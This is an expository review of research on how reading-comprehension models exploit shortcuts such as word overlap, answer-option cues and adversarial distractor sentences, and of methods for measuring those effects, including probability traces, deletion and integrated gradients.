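When the missing word in CBT was a verb or preposition, an older type of network scored slightly higher with the question alone than with the full input (55.7% against 52.5% for verbs). Kaushik and Lipton also tested bAbI, a set of 20 artificial tasks with sentences made from templates. A network given only the passage scored above 50% on 14 of them.

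Question-option overlap explains almost none of this. The candidates in the cloze tests are single words or names, and a network can choose the one that best fits the gap. For example, "cup" fits "She poured the tea into the ____" better than "horse" does, though neither word occurs in the sentence.

The SQuAD result also shows that a low partial-input score rules out many shortcuts but not word matching between the question and the passage. Matching a SQuAD question's words usually leads to the sentence with the answer, but a model needs both texts to do this.

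Liusie, Raina and Gales (2023), in *"World Knowledge" in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, address this question more directly because their datasets have full-text options. They trained a separate network for each combination of inputs on RACE++ (an enlarged version of RACE), CosmosQA (everyday situations) and ReClor (graduate-level logical reasoning). An appendix to the 2022 version of their paper gives the accuracy for each combination.

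| Input | RACE++ | CosmosQA | ReClor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Options | 41.8% | 57.4% | 49.0% |
| Question and options | 57.3% | 68.5% | 51.8% |
| Passage and options | 68.2% | 79.0% | 68.4% |
| All three | 85.0% | 84.5% | 69.8% |

The second and third rows give a rough limit on how much of the passage-free advantage overlap can explain. A network given only the options cannot compare them with the question, so overlap can only contribute to the gain from adding the question. On RACE++ the passage-free network beats guessing by 32.3 points, and 15.6 of those come from adding the question. The question adds 11.1 of 43.5 points on CosmosQA and 2.8 of 26.8 on ReClor. Overlap should therefore explain no more than about half of the advantage on RACE++, a quarter on CosmosQA and a tenth on ReClor.

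These limits aren't strict. If three of four options mention a coach, the question probably does too, so a network given only the options could pick up a little of the cue. But the error is more likely to be in the other direction, because the question also helps in ways unrelated to repeated words. In one RACE++ question about the name of Mina's sister, anyone can rule out the male names without any helpful word overlap between the question and the options.

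### How sure is a model without the passage?

Average accuracy doesn't show whether a model is fairly sure about a few questions or slightly better than guessing on all of them. Liusie and colleagues therefore turn its probabilities into an effective number of options, N:

N = 2^H, where H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

pᵢ is the probability the model gives option i, and H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Four equally likely options give H = 2 and N = 4, so the model has ruled nothing out. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give N of about 2.6. If the model puts all the probability on one option, N is 1. For a good reading question, N should be close to 4 when the model doesn't see the passage.

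On many RACE++ questions, the passage-free network had an N close to 1 and was usually right. On others, N was between 2 and 3, which suggests the network had ruled out one or two weak distractors. Three graduate students then answered the 100 questions with the lowest N and the 100 with the highest, also without the passages. They got 92% of the low-N questions right and 32% of the high-N questions.

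People can answer mostly the same questions without reading the passage, so general knowledge and implausible distractors are a likely explanation. Word overlap could also contribute, because test-wise students can use it too. N measures how much the question and options give away, regardless of the cue.

Liusie and colleagues also estimated how much the passage contributes by subtracting the entropy with the passage from the entropy without it. The passage raised the students' accuracy by about 70 points on the 50 questions with the largest drop in entropy, but by less than 25 points on the 50 with the smallest.

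Another result from the 2022 appendix distinguishes habits that suit one dataset from more general ones. When Liusie and colleagues trained a network on RACE++ and tested it on CosmosQA, it scored 21.4%, below chance, with only the options, but 54.0% with the question as well. The network's knowledge of how questions and options fit together therefore carried over to CosmosQA, but what it had learned from RACE++ options alone did not. Both general knowledge and a preference for repeated words would carry over in this way.

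### What the options give away on their own

*No Question, No Passage, No Problem* (2025) tested large language models on the answer options alone, without the passage or the question. The models still beat the majority baseline (always choosing the most common answer) on all five reading benchmarks. Direct overlap with the question can't explain this, because the models weren't given one. The study also had models discard the options one by one, or imagine a passage that would make an option correct. Both strategies were about as accurate as the plain options-only test, which the study takes as a sign of reasoning as well as flaws in the data. But similar accuracy doesn't show that the models used these strategies to reach their original answers.

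*Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) had earlier found that language models given only the options beat the majority baseline in 11 of 12 comparisons. The highest score was 58.5%, on HellaSwag, where guessing gets about 25%. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a language model wrote its distractors, so a model may be able to tell them apart by style. VCR has a similar problem because its correct answers and distractors also came from different sources, but in HellaSwag the difference shows without the question.

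These tests ask the model to answer as well as it can from the input it has. The options-only prompt in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) states that the question is missing and tells the model to "use any strategy necessary". A good score under such instructions shows that the options contain clues, but not that the model relies on them when it has the whole question.

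Some of the clues are single words. *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models* (Huang and Zhu, 2023) introduces ICQ, a tool for finding them. For each feature, such as a particular word, a negation or a spelling mistake, ICQ scores how unevenly the options that have it split between right and wrong. It lowers the score if the split differs between the training and test data, since a cue has to hold in both to be useful. ICQ then compares a trained model's accuracy on examples with and without the feature.

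The five strongest cues in RACE were the words "above", "b", "c", "probably" and "may". The first three presumably come from options such as "all of the above" or "both B and C". Overlap was among the five strongest cues in only one of the ten datasets, an edited set of arguments called ARCT_adv, and the score for overlap there was practically zero.

This isn't good evidence against question-option overlap, because ICQ's overlap feature records only whether an option shares at least one content word with the context it is judged against. In a reading test, that context includes the passage, so nearly every option will share a word with it. The feature doesn't count matches or show which option has the most. ICQ does show that a model can learn some things from RACE's options that are unrelated to the question's wording.

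Familiarity can also give the correct option away. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) searched Wikipedia for passages related to a question's options, without using the question itself. They then assigned each passage to the option it most resembled and picked the option with the most passages. If the options were Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, this method would probably pick Paris regardless of the question. It beat guessing by up to 9.0 points on three sets of factual questions.

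Two of the three sets are private university exams, so a language model is unlikely to have seen them in training. A model may have memorised public test questions, and memorised answers would look like clever use of the options. Simple rules, such as counting words or picking the longest option, don't have this problem. With language models, it can be hard to tell memory of a test from general knowledge. For example, a model without access to the video correctly answered an LVBench question about the colour of the coat Melania Trump wore to a meeting in Helsinki. It might have learned this from news reports or from the benchmark itself, and Piercy and colleagues don't claim memorisation without firmer proof.

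### When the model has the full question

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tried to measure how much models gain from combining the question with the options, beyond what the options give away alone. In one condition, the model sees both from the start and reasons about them. In another, it reasons about the question first and sees the options only when it has to choose. The measure is

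E = (accuracy with options from the start − accuracy with options only) − (accuracy with options at the end − chance)

Suppose a model scores 80% with the options from the start, 35% with only the options, and 62% with the options at the end, and chance is 25%. Then E = (80 − 35) − (62 − 25) = 45 − 37 = 8 points.

Given only the options, Qwen3 32B, the best model in this comparison, scored 13 points above guessing. On PIQA, which has two options per question, all but one of the reasoning models scored above 80% without the question. The Qwen models also had a higher E than any model that doesn't reason before answering.

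Word overlap between the question and the options counts toward E, because a model can use it only when it sees both together. But E also includes legitimate methods, such as putting each option into the question to see whether it works, or ruling out answers of the wrong size, so a model could have a high E without using overlap. Measuring E again with options reworded to share fewer words with the question would show how much of it comes from overlap.

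## Do trained models change their answers when matching words are added or removed?

If a trained model relies on matching words, it should do best on questions whose words reappear near the answer. Rondeau and Hazen (2018, ACL workshop on Machine Reading for Question Answering) looked for this pattern in six neural systems' answers to 10,570 SQuAD questions. They called a question easy if all six systems got it exactly right (56% of questions) and hard if no system's answer partly matched the correct one (4%).

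They then counted how many of the question's words occur within ten words of the correct answer. They measured how well this count separates easy from hard questions using AUC, the chance that a random easy question has a higher count than a random hard one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC was 0.70 for easy against hard questions, but only 0.60 for easy questions against all the rest. A standard measure of reading difficulty reached 0.53 on the second comparison, so the count of matching words doesn't just reflect how difficult the text is to read.

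Of the questions whose answer was a name, date or number, 72% were easy, compared with 44% of the others. Rondeau and Hazen conclude that the systems behave as if they identify the type of answer a question needs, then pick the candidate of that type with the most question words around it. They doubt that any system literally follows these steps. All their features combined separated easy from hard questions with an AUC of only 0.74, so much of the difference remains unexplained.

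Sen and Saffari, in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, trained a BERT model on each of five datasets and tested every model on all five. More models answered correctly when the question and passage shared more words. But when the passage didn't contain an answer, more shared words led more models to give one anyway. We would expect this from models that treat shared words as a sign of an answer, though unanswerable questions that share many words with the passage may also be harder for people, because they look answerable.

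Zhao (2019) sorted 300 RACE questions by the skill they require. BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, scored 92% on the 150 lexical-matching questions, but answered only three of the 16 relation questions (19%) and three of the 8 arithmetic questions (37.5%) correctly. With so few questions, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 7% to 43% for relations and 14% to 69% for arithmetic. They overlap, and both include the 25% expected from guessing, so we can't tell which skill is weaker or whether the model has either. The gap between matching and relation questions is too large to be chance, but matching questions are probably easier for any reader.

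### Adding a sentence that resembles the question

All of these comparisons are between different questions. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) instead kept the question and answer the same and added a distractor sentence to the end of the passage. They built the sentence in four steps, shown here for the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

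1. Change what the question asks about. A program replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with words that occur in similar contexts. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign", while the other words stay.
2. Pick a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Here it is "Central Park".
3. Turn the new question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 grammar rules. This gives "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
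4. Have five crowdworkers correct the sentence, and have three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the real answer.

The sentence keeps four of the question's six content words (division, handles, television, distribution). A reader who notices that it is about NBC can ignore it, but a system that counts shared words will score it highly.

In the strict version of the test, the researchers tried every approved sentence on a model and kept the one that produced the worst answer. The average F1 of 16 published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4 on a sample of 1,000 SQuAD questions. In a milder version, they picked the approved sentence at random, and the average fell to about 47.

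People might be misled by such a sentence too, so Jia and Liang gave the same passages to crowdworkers. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 in the strict version, mostly because that version takes the worst result from up to five groups of people, and at least one group may well make a mistake on any given question. With a single random sentence, human F1 was 89.2, a fall of only 3.4 points. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the sentences that had misled one model and found only one that could count as a real answer to the question.

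When one of the four main models switched to a wrong answer, that answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. For people, the figure was 27.3%.

Two further patterns suggest that shared words caused the errors. One of the main models, an ensemble of BiDAF networks, kept its correct answer more often when the original passage repeated the question's wording. The question and the original passage shared four consecutive words in 41.5% of the cases where the model's answer stayed correct, compared with 21.0% of the cases where it failed. The model also did better on short questions, where changing one word removes a larger share of the overlap between the question and the distractor than it does in long ones. The model's choice therefore seems to depend on how closely the original passage and the distractor each match the question.

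### Question words and strange text

A model may also fail because the added text is unlike anything in its training data. This is less of a concern with sentences that people have corrected, but Jia and Liang also tested ten-word strings that didn't have to be grammatical. A search program repeatedly swapped in common English words and words from the question to find the string that made a model's answer least accurate. The average F1 of four models fell from about 76 to 6.7.

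When the search could use only common words, F1 fell to 46.1. Gibberish built without deliberately using the question's words therefore lowers these models' F1 by about 30 points, and letting the search use those words lowers it by another 39. The strangeness of the text can't explain the second drop, because both kinds of string are gibberish. The comparison isn't perfect, since adding the question's words also gives the search more words to choose from.

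These results are for models from 2017 or earlier. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) criticises researchers for citing them as if they described later systems. In the strict test, the best of the original models fell from 81 to 39, BERT-base (2018) from 87 to 64, and XLNet-base (2019) from 89 to 69. The drop roughly halved within two years, but XLNet-base's 20-point loss is still far more than people lost to a random distractor.

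### Removing shared words from the answer sentence

Adding a sentence that shares words with the question shows that matching words can lead a model away from the right answer. To test whether the model also depends on matching words in ordinary passages, which may not contain a misleading sentence, researchers have to remove those words.

In *TASA*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2022) edited the sentence containing the correct answer in SQuAD passages and left the rest of each passage unchanged. In one test, they deleted one type of word that the sentence shared with the question (names, other content words or function words). In another, they kept only the answer and the shared words of one type. The table gives the change in F1.

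| Change to the answer sentence | BERT | BiDAF |
|---|---|---|
| None (original F1) | 88.2 | 76.0 |
| Remove shared names | −4.2 | −6.3 |
| Remove other shared content words | −16.7 | −24.5 |
| Remove shared function words | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Keep only shared names | −15.9 | −18.0 |
| Keep only other shared content words | −1.8 | +4.3 |
| Keep only shared function words | −22.3 | −22.7 |

One question asks which city the Moscone Center is located in. When the researchers kept only the answer and the content words shared with the question, other than names, the answer sentence became "Was located San Francisco". The models did about as well on sentences like this as on the originals, even though this one no longer mentions the Moscone Center.

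The drops in accuracy after removing words are harder to interpret. Deleting content words also deletes information, so a careful reader would probably lose some accuracy too. The results for keeping only certain words are more informative, because the model has lost most of what the sentence said. Such short sentences leave little to choose besides the answer, but that doesn't seem to explain the results for content words, since scores fell by 16 to 23 points on sentences with only names or function words, which are also short. However, the researchers didn't equalise the number of words across the three types, so content words may have an advantage because there are more of them.

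BERT still scored about 71.5 without the shared content words. It may have used synonyms, the names that remained, or the type of answer the question called for. So on SQuAD, shared content words were usually enough for BERT to find the answer, but it could often find it without them.

Sen and Saffari removed the second half of every question, so that "Who was the Norse leader" became "Who was". On SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD that adds unanswerable questions, F1 fell from 75.6 to 36.4. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, it fell only from 73.5 to 61.4, and the model still scored 50.3 when given only the first word. With so little to match, the model must have found many of these answers another way. A simple rule that picks the first person in the passage for "who", the first date for "when" and so on scored 35.9 on Natural Questions, which suggests that answer type and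 position account for some of the model's score. How much a model depends on the question's words therefore varies with the dataset.

### Scrambled text in multiple-choice tests

Si, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, tested BERT-large, the bigger version of BERT, by adding matching words to the passage and to the options. For the passage, they combined the question with its wrong options, scrambled the word order, and put the result at the end. For example, one MCScript passage describes someone waking up at 7:00, and the options are "9:00 am" and "seven o'clock". The added text mixes the question's words with "9:00 am" in scrambled order, so it contains no statement about when anyone woke up.

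In a separate experiment, they trained BERT on passages with scrambled word order, or with no passages, and tested it on normal questions and passages. The table gives accuracy in percent. DREAM is a set of questions about dialogues, taken from English exams, and MCScript2.0 is a harder successor to MCScript.

| Dataset | Guessing | Normal BERT | Scrambled text added at test | Trained on scrambled passages | Trained without passages |
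|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTest, MC160 | 25.0 | 74.7 | 32.1 | 60.2 | 38.7 |
| MCTest, MC500 | 25.0 | 69.3 | 31.6 | 50.8 | 38.7 |
| RACE, middle school | 25.0 | 75.6 | 41.0 | 63.2 | 48.1 |
| RACE, high school | 25.0 | 64.7 | 34.5 | 56.6 | 51.5 |
| MCScript | 50.0 | 87.7 | 36.2 | 86.5 | 76.8 |
| MCScript2.0 | 50.0 | 83.9 | 41.2 | 81.6 | 73.6 |
| DREAM | 33.3 | 62.8 | 42.0 | 46.8 | 41.9 |

The two MCScript results are the most informative about the added text because BERT scored 36% and 41%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Confusion alone would not push the score below chance, so the added words must have drawn BERT towards the wrong option. They increase that option's overlap with the passage and place words from that option next to words from the question.

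Si and colleagues then left the passage unchanged and replaced each wrong option with a scrambled sentence from the passage. BERT's accuracy fell to 14.5% on MCScript and 15.4% on MCScript2.0, meaning that it usually chose a scrambled sentence over the correct answer.

Another of their tests gives the opposite impression. They added the words of the correct answer to every wrong option and scrambled the result. Each wrong option then shared at least as many words with the passage as the correct one, so a program that only counted matches could never rank the correct answer higher. BERT's accuracy barely changed on MC160 (73.5%) and rose from 62.8% to 76.1% on DREAM, but fell to 50.0% on high-school RACE. BERT must therefore have been using something besides the number of matches, possibly the fact that the wrong options were gibberish.

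Readable text also misled the model. When Si and colleagues added a readable sentence from the passage to each wrong option, accuracy on MC160 fell to 17.5%, compared with 46.5% when they also scrambled the words. This answers part of the objection about unnatural text, but it raises the other objection again, because a hurried person might also choose an option that combines a wrong answer with a true statement from the passage. Si and colleagues assume that people would still choose correctly, but they didn't test this.

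The researchers concluded from the training experiment that BERT can solve these tasks without correct word order. The MCScript results fit that conclusion. Training on scrambled passages lowered the score by 1.2 points, while training without passages lowered it by 10.9, so the model kept most of what it gained from the training passages. The DREAM results don't fit, because scrambling lowered the score by 16.0 points and removing the passages lowered it by 20.9. Even the MCScript result doesn't prove that the model ignores word order when it answers a question, because BERT had already learned from a large amount of normal text before this training and the test passages were in normal order.

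### Options that attract models for other reasons

Changing an option can also change a model's answer for reasons other than matching words. In *Using Adversarial Attacks to Reveal the Statistical Bias in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Lin, Zou and Ding (2021) tried 8,372 options from RACE on 346 questions about other passages. For each option, they calculated how often a model scored it above all four of the question's own options, which a model that read properly would almost never do.

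Some combined options, such as "all of the above" and "A, B and C", were chosen on about 80% of questions. Ordinary statements could also be chosen often, such as "The passage doesn't tell us the end of the story of the movie", which was chosen on about 34% of questions, whatever the passage was about. The researchers call these magnet options. They then replaced one wrong option in each RACE test question with a magnet option and measured accuracy again.

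| Model | Original options | With "A, B and C" | With the movie statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 68.1% | 16.7% | 52.4% |
| ALBERT-large | 75.2% | 6.4% | 50.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 84.6% | 29.7% | 79.8% |

ALBERT and RoBERTa are later variants of BERT. Word overlap explains these results poorly, because the same option attracts models on hundreds of unrelated questions, and "A, B and C" has almost no content to match. Lin and colleagues suggest instead that the models have learned what correct answers in RACE tend to look like. Many of the options that attract models most strongly are negative or cautious statements ("Not all of it can be avoided") or general lessons ("one good turn deserves another"). This fits the single-word cues that Huang and Zhu found in RACE's options. The preference seems to come from training on RACE, because different options attracted a model before and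 after this training.

Twenty people answered ten normal questions and ten with a magnet option. They got 90% of the normal questions and 94% of the others right, so the magnets didn't mislead them. But the comparison is unfair to the models when the magnet option is "A, B and C". People can read the other options and check whether all three are true. These models score each option separately, without the text of A, B and C as input, so they can only use how often such an option is correct.

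Magnet options suggest a problem with tests that rewrite the answer options, including those of Si and colleagues. A new option that shares more words with the passage may also sound more like a typical right answer, so either could explain a change in the model's answer. Researchers need a control that changes an option's style without adding matching words.

### Passages edited by a language model

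Levy, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2023), in *Guiding LLM to Fool Itself*, had GPT-4 edit passages from SQuAD and NewsQA to mislead other language models. The edits are fluent, which avoids the problem of scrambled text, and they add and remove matching words in the same passage. GPT-4 worked through five steps:

1. Write a distractor sentence that reuses many of the question's words but changes one important detail.
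2. Write longer versions of that sentence.
3. Try the distractor at the beginning and at the end of the passage.
4. Insert words between the correct answer and the nearest question word.
5. Rewrite the text around the answer without the question's words, keeping names.

When a step produced several versions, the researchers kept the one that most misled an older model, GPT-3.5. They then checked the edited passages by hand and discarded any where the edits affected the correct answer, leaving 490 of 600.

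One question from a later version of the dataset asks when the V&A, a London museum, received the Talbot Hughes collection. The answer is 1913. The edited passage opens with a statement that the museum received the Picasso collection in 1998. It also puts 1913 and the name of the Talbot Hughes collection two sentences apart, while the original has them in the same sentence.

The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the correct text.

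| Model | SQuAD, original | SQuAD, edited | NewsQA, original | NewsQA, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 83.4 | 42.9 | 54.2 | 23.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | 62.7 | 67.6 | 48.5 |
| PaLM 2 | 86.2 | 72.0 | 38.3 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4 | 95.6 | 75.7 | 71.3 | 60.8 |

GPT-3.5's score fell so far partly because the edits were chosen for misleading it most. The other models were not used to choose the edits, and GPT-4 still lost 20 points on SQuAD, even though it had generated the edits itself.

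It is less clear how much of this fall is due to matching words. As a control, Levy and colleagues had GPT-4 extend the SQuAD passages and rephrase the answer sentences without any instructions about shortcuts. GPT-4's score fell by ten points, half as much as with the targeted edits. So about half of the original fall could come from the passage being longer and reworded. The other half can't all be attributed to shortcuts either, because the targeted edits were also selected by testing them against GPT-3.5.

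Levy and colleagues then tested two kinds of edit separately on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding a basic distractor lowered its score from 81.8 to 72.2, and rewording the answer sentence lowered it to 78.5. The full set of edits lowered it to 58.5, a much larger drop than the two separate drops combined. They suggest that the edits may reinforce each other. That would make sense if the model compares how well different parts of the passage match the question, since the distractor strengthens the false match and the rewording weakens the true one. However, the full set also includes longer distractors and selects the most misleading version, so it does more than combine the two edits.

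Rewording the answer sentence can also make a passage harder to understand. In the V&A example, a reader now has to connect "1913", "a pivotal year" and "this addition" to find the date. The hand check confirmed that the answer was still correct but didn't measure how many people would find it.

### Ordinary edits

All of these changes were designed to mislead a model, so they are weak evidence of how often it would fail in normal use. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, replaced SQuAD passages with other versions of the same paragraphs from Wikipedia's edit history. They kept only passages in which the answer to at least one question still appeared. Across 16 models from the BERT family, F1 fell by at most 1.0% on the original SQuAD and 1.5% on SQuAD 2.0. On the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 alone, the largest fall was 3.1%.

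These small drops show that the models can handle ordinary rewording, but they may still rely on word matching. Wikipedia editors aren't trying to remove the words a question uses or to add a sentence that imitates it, so most of the useful matches probably remain.

Wu and colleagues also found that the sentence containing the answer was unchanged for 34.5% of the answerable SQuAD 2.0 questions that at least one model got wrong after the edit, compared with 71.5% of those that every model still got right. Edits to that sentence therefore seem to matter most, but this would be true whether a model matches words there or reads the sentence properly.

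## What do token-by-token probabilities show about numbers and content words?

Comparing accuracy before and after an edit can show that a model depends on the changed text, but not which word influenced a particular answer. A probability trace can show this for a single question. An evaluator reveals the question one token at a time and records each option's probability after every token. If a word makes the model favour an option, that option's probability should jump when the word is revealed.

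No published study seems to have tracked the probabilities a reading model gives to answer options token by token through a question and reported what happens at matching numbers or content words. Recent work mostly tracks probabilities through a model's own reasoning, and older work on reading models measures the influence of words and paragraphs in other ways.

### How to record a trace

Let pₜ(i) be the probability of option i after the first t tokens. The effect of token t is

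Δₜ(i) = pₜ(i) − pₜ₋₁(i)

The effects of all the tokens add up to the total change between the start and the end of the text.

The evaluator has to prompt for a choice at every step, because a model partway through a question would not otherwise name an option next. *STEP* (2026) cuts off a model's reasoning at a given point, adds the words "Final Answer:" and reads the scores of the candidate answers at the next position. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) instead adds the opening of a fixed answer format, so that the next token should be an option letter.

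*BayesBench* (2026) describes someone's behaviour one aspect at a time and asks after each whether the person was in the wrong. It removes the question before revealing the next aspect, so earlier checks can't influence later ones. It also asks each question twice, with the letters A and B swapped, and averages the results to even out any preference for one letter.

Most of these traces start from a complete question. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026), for example, defines its trace as the probability of each answer given the whole question and the first k tokens of the model's reasoning. A jump in that trace shows the effect of a reasoning step, not of a word in the question. To trace the effect of the question's words, an evaluator would give the model the passage, the first t tokens of the question, all the options and a prompt for the answer, and repeat this for every t.

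A softmax over the options can hide a problem with the prompt because it doesn't show their combined probability. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) found that Gemma3 could write "No" while giving almost no probability to "no", the form the researchers were scoring. In a check on 90 examples, adding "The answer is" raised the median combined probability of the two candidate answers from about 0.00000003 to 0.595. A trace should therefore also record the combined probability.

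If a model reasons before answering, even a well-prompted trace shows only its initial preference. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes that the probability of an option letter at the first position doesn't measure how likely the model is to end up choosing that option.

The scale matters too. With two options, the softmax formula implies that

log(p(A) / p(B)) = score of A − score of B

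The left side is the log-odds of A. A rise in p(A) from 0.50 to 0.68 adds about 0.75 to the log-odds, and so does a rise from 0.95 to 0.976. Someone who looked only at probabilities would think the word that caused the second rise had hardly any effect. For options scored by their full text, *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) uses a similar measure, the gap between the two highest average log-probabilities per token.

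### The club example as a trace

In the club example, option A ("Because 30 children had to travel") repeats two of the question's words, but option B ("Because it had grown") is correct. The probabilities below are invented.

| Question so far | p(A) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the club with | 0.50 | – |
| Why did the club with 30 | 0.68 | +0.18 |
| Why did the club with 30 children | 0.74 | +0.06 |
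| Why did the club with 30 children need another coach? | 0.66 | −0.08 |

The jump at "30" is reasonable in itself, because a sensible reader who had seen only "Why did the club with 30" might also expect the answer to mention 30. The rest of the question should then point the reader to the sentence about hiring a coach and to the club's growth. The invented model shifts only slightly in that direction and still gives A the highest probability at the end.

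To check whether matching words caused this preference, the evaluator can delete "with 30 children", which leaves "Why did the club need another coach?" The right answer is still B. If the final p(A) falls from 0.66 to 0.41, the phrase was raising p(A) by 0.25, and the model can answer correctly without it. If p(A) stays at 0.66, the evaluator must look for another explanation.

Deleting the phrase also shortens the question and removes information, since "30" identifies the point in the club's history that the question is about. Replacing "children" with "members" is a finer test because it keeps the length and most of the meaning but removes one match with option A. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) uses this kind of control to study how a model's earlier answers affect its later ones. The two versions of each conversation differ only in a single token, a "Yes" or "No" given as the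 model's earlier answer, so any difference in the model's computation must begin there.

The starting value also needs a control. The invented trace starts at 0.50, but real options may not start with equal probabilities. Lin and colleagues found options that models preferred on hundreds of unrelated questions, so a high p(A) at the start may reflect the wording of A alone, not the passage or question. Changes during the trace are more informative than its level, especially if the evaluator also traces the same options with a question that shares no words with the options.

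Even the changes depend on word order. Suppose the evaluator also tries the unfinished question with only one of the two matching words. The figures for this case are invented too.

| Matching words in the unfinished question | p(A) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| "30" only | 0.68 |
| "children" only | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.74 |

Either word alone produces most of the increase in p(A), so in the trace most of the increase appears at whichever word comes first. The trace shows an effect of 0.18 for "30" and 0.06 for "children", but when both words are present, deleting "30" lowers p(A) by only 0.04 and deleting "children" lowers it by 0.06.

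Averaging over both orders gives 0.11 for "30" and 0.13 for "children". This average, known as the Shapley value, is fairer but impractical for long texts, because even ten words have more than 3.6 million possible orders, most of them ungrammatical. In practice, an evaluator would compare the trace with a few deletions and replacements.

### Deletion and gradients

Deletion is one of two common ways to measure a word's effect on a model that has the whole text. The evaluator removes the word, or replaces it with a blank token, and measures how much the answer's score changes.

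The other way uses gradients. A model represents each token as a vector, and the gradient shows how quickly the answer's score would change if that vector changed slightly. The gradient at a single point can mislead, since a word may have had a large effect that has levelled off. Integrated gradients therefore average over a path from a blank token's vector x′ to the actual word's vector x:

effect = (x − x′) × (average gradient between x′ and x)

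Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested both methods on five BERT-family models, using questions such as "Which film came out earlier, Blind Shaft or The Mask Of Fu Manchu?" They replaced "earlier" with "later", which made the other film correct, and then tried comparison words that the models hadn't seen in training.

The first three columns of the table give F1. The last two give the share of questions on which the comparison word received significantly more credit than the other question words, excluding film titles and verbs. These shares apparently cover only questions that the model answered correctly both before and after the swap.

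| Model | Original question | Opposite word | Unseen word | Stands out under deletion | Stands out under gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 99.4 | 98.9 | 77.2 | 67.0% | 33.8% |
| BERT-large | 98.9 | 93.1 | 68.7 | 65.9% | 34.1% |
| BERT-base | 98.4 | 91.8 | 58.1 | 69.0% | 83.8% |
| BERT-medium | 97.4 | 96.5 | 64.4 | 42.0% | 82.2% |
| BERT-small | 68.2 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 16.3% | 86.3% |

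A model that ignored the comparison word would give the same answer to both versions of a question and get one of them wrong. The four larger models answered nearly all of both versions correctly, so the word must have affected their answers. Yet for the two largest models, the word's gradient score stood out on only about a third of the questions. A low gradient score therefore doesn't show that a word had no effect.

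The two methods also rank the models in nearly opposite orders. Ray Choudhury and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients may be unreliable for this purpose. One limitation is that they reduced the list of numbers for each token to a single vector length. A length can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether a word raised or lowered the score, which an evaluator needs to know to study matching.

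Another possibility is that the smallest model depended too heavily on a few words. BERT-small answered exactly right 87% of the original questions that contained "earlier", "first" or "older", but only 28% of the others. Those three were the most frequent comparison words in training. The results for unseen words fit this explanation, since four of the five models did much worse with them than with familiar opposites. These models seem to have learned particular words instead of a general idea of comparison.

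This dependence on familiar words isn't keyword matching as defined above, because the word "earlier" doesn't have to appear near the answer. A content word can therefore cause a jump in a trace without matching anything. To attribute the jump to matching, the evaluator has to show that the jump shrinks when the word is no longer in the option or passage.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues also tested whether simple matching could explain their models' scores on a different kind of question, in which the reader must work out whom a word such as "he" refers to. A program chose the sentence that shared the most words with the question, then picked a name or other phrase of the expected type from it. It reached an F1 of 21.5, compared with 50.9 for BERT-small, the weakest model. The models must therefore have used a more successful method, though it may not be any closer to understanding.

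### Probabilities inside an option

A trace through the question shows which question word changes the model's preference. An evaluator can also use the token log-probabilities in an option's score, as *JET* (2026) defines them, to see which of the option's words gain probability.

Suppose an evaluator scores option A by its full text, with and without "with 30 children" in the question. The following probabilities are invented.

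| Word in option A | Probability without the phrase | Probability with the phrase | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.02 | 0.20 | +2.3 |
| children | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.7 |
| travel | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

All of the gain in probability comes from the two repeated words. The phrase has made option A's wording more likely without making travelling a more likely reason.

A language model may give a recently used word a higher probability whatever the question, so scoring options by their full text could favour an option that repeats words, even if the model wouldn't choose it from a list. Lettered scoring avoids this problem because the model scores only "A" or "B". If p(A) rises at "30" under both methods, repetition is less likely to explain the rise.

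### Left-to-right models and the order of the prompt

Most current chat models use causal masking, which means that the representation of each token can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones. If the options come before the passage, the model represents them without any information from the passage.

In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested 21 left-to-right models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on four-option questions from LogiQA (logical reasoning), SciQ (science) and the middle-school and high-school parts of RACE. The models scored 14.7 points higher on average when the passage came before the question and options than when it came after them.

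| Prompt | LogiQA | SciQ | RACE, middle school | RACE, high school | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage first | 39.1 | 94.2 | 74.3 | 69.5 | 69.3 |
| Passage first, but hidden from the options | 30.5 | 60.9 | 39.5 | 38.9 | 42.5 |
| Passage last | 32.9 | 86.9 | 49.6 | 48.8 | 54.5 |
| Passage last, then the options again | 35.6 | 91.8 | 63.6 | 59.7 | 62.8 |

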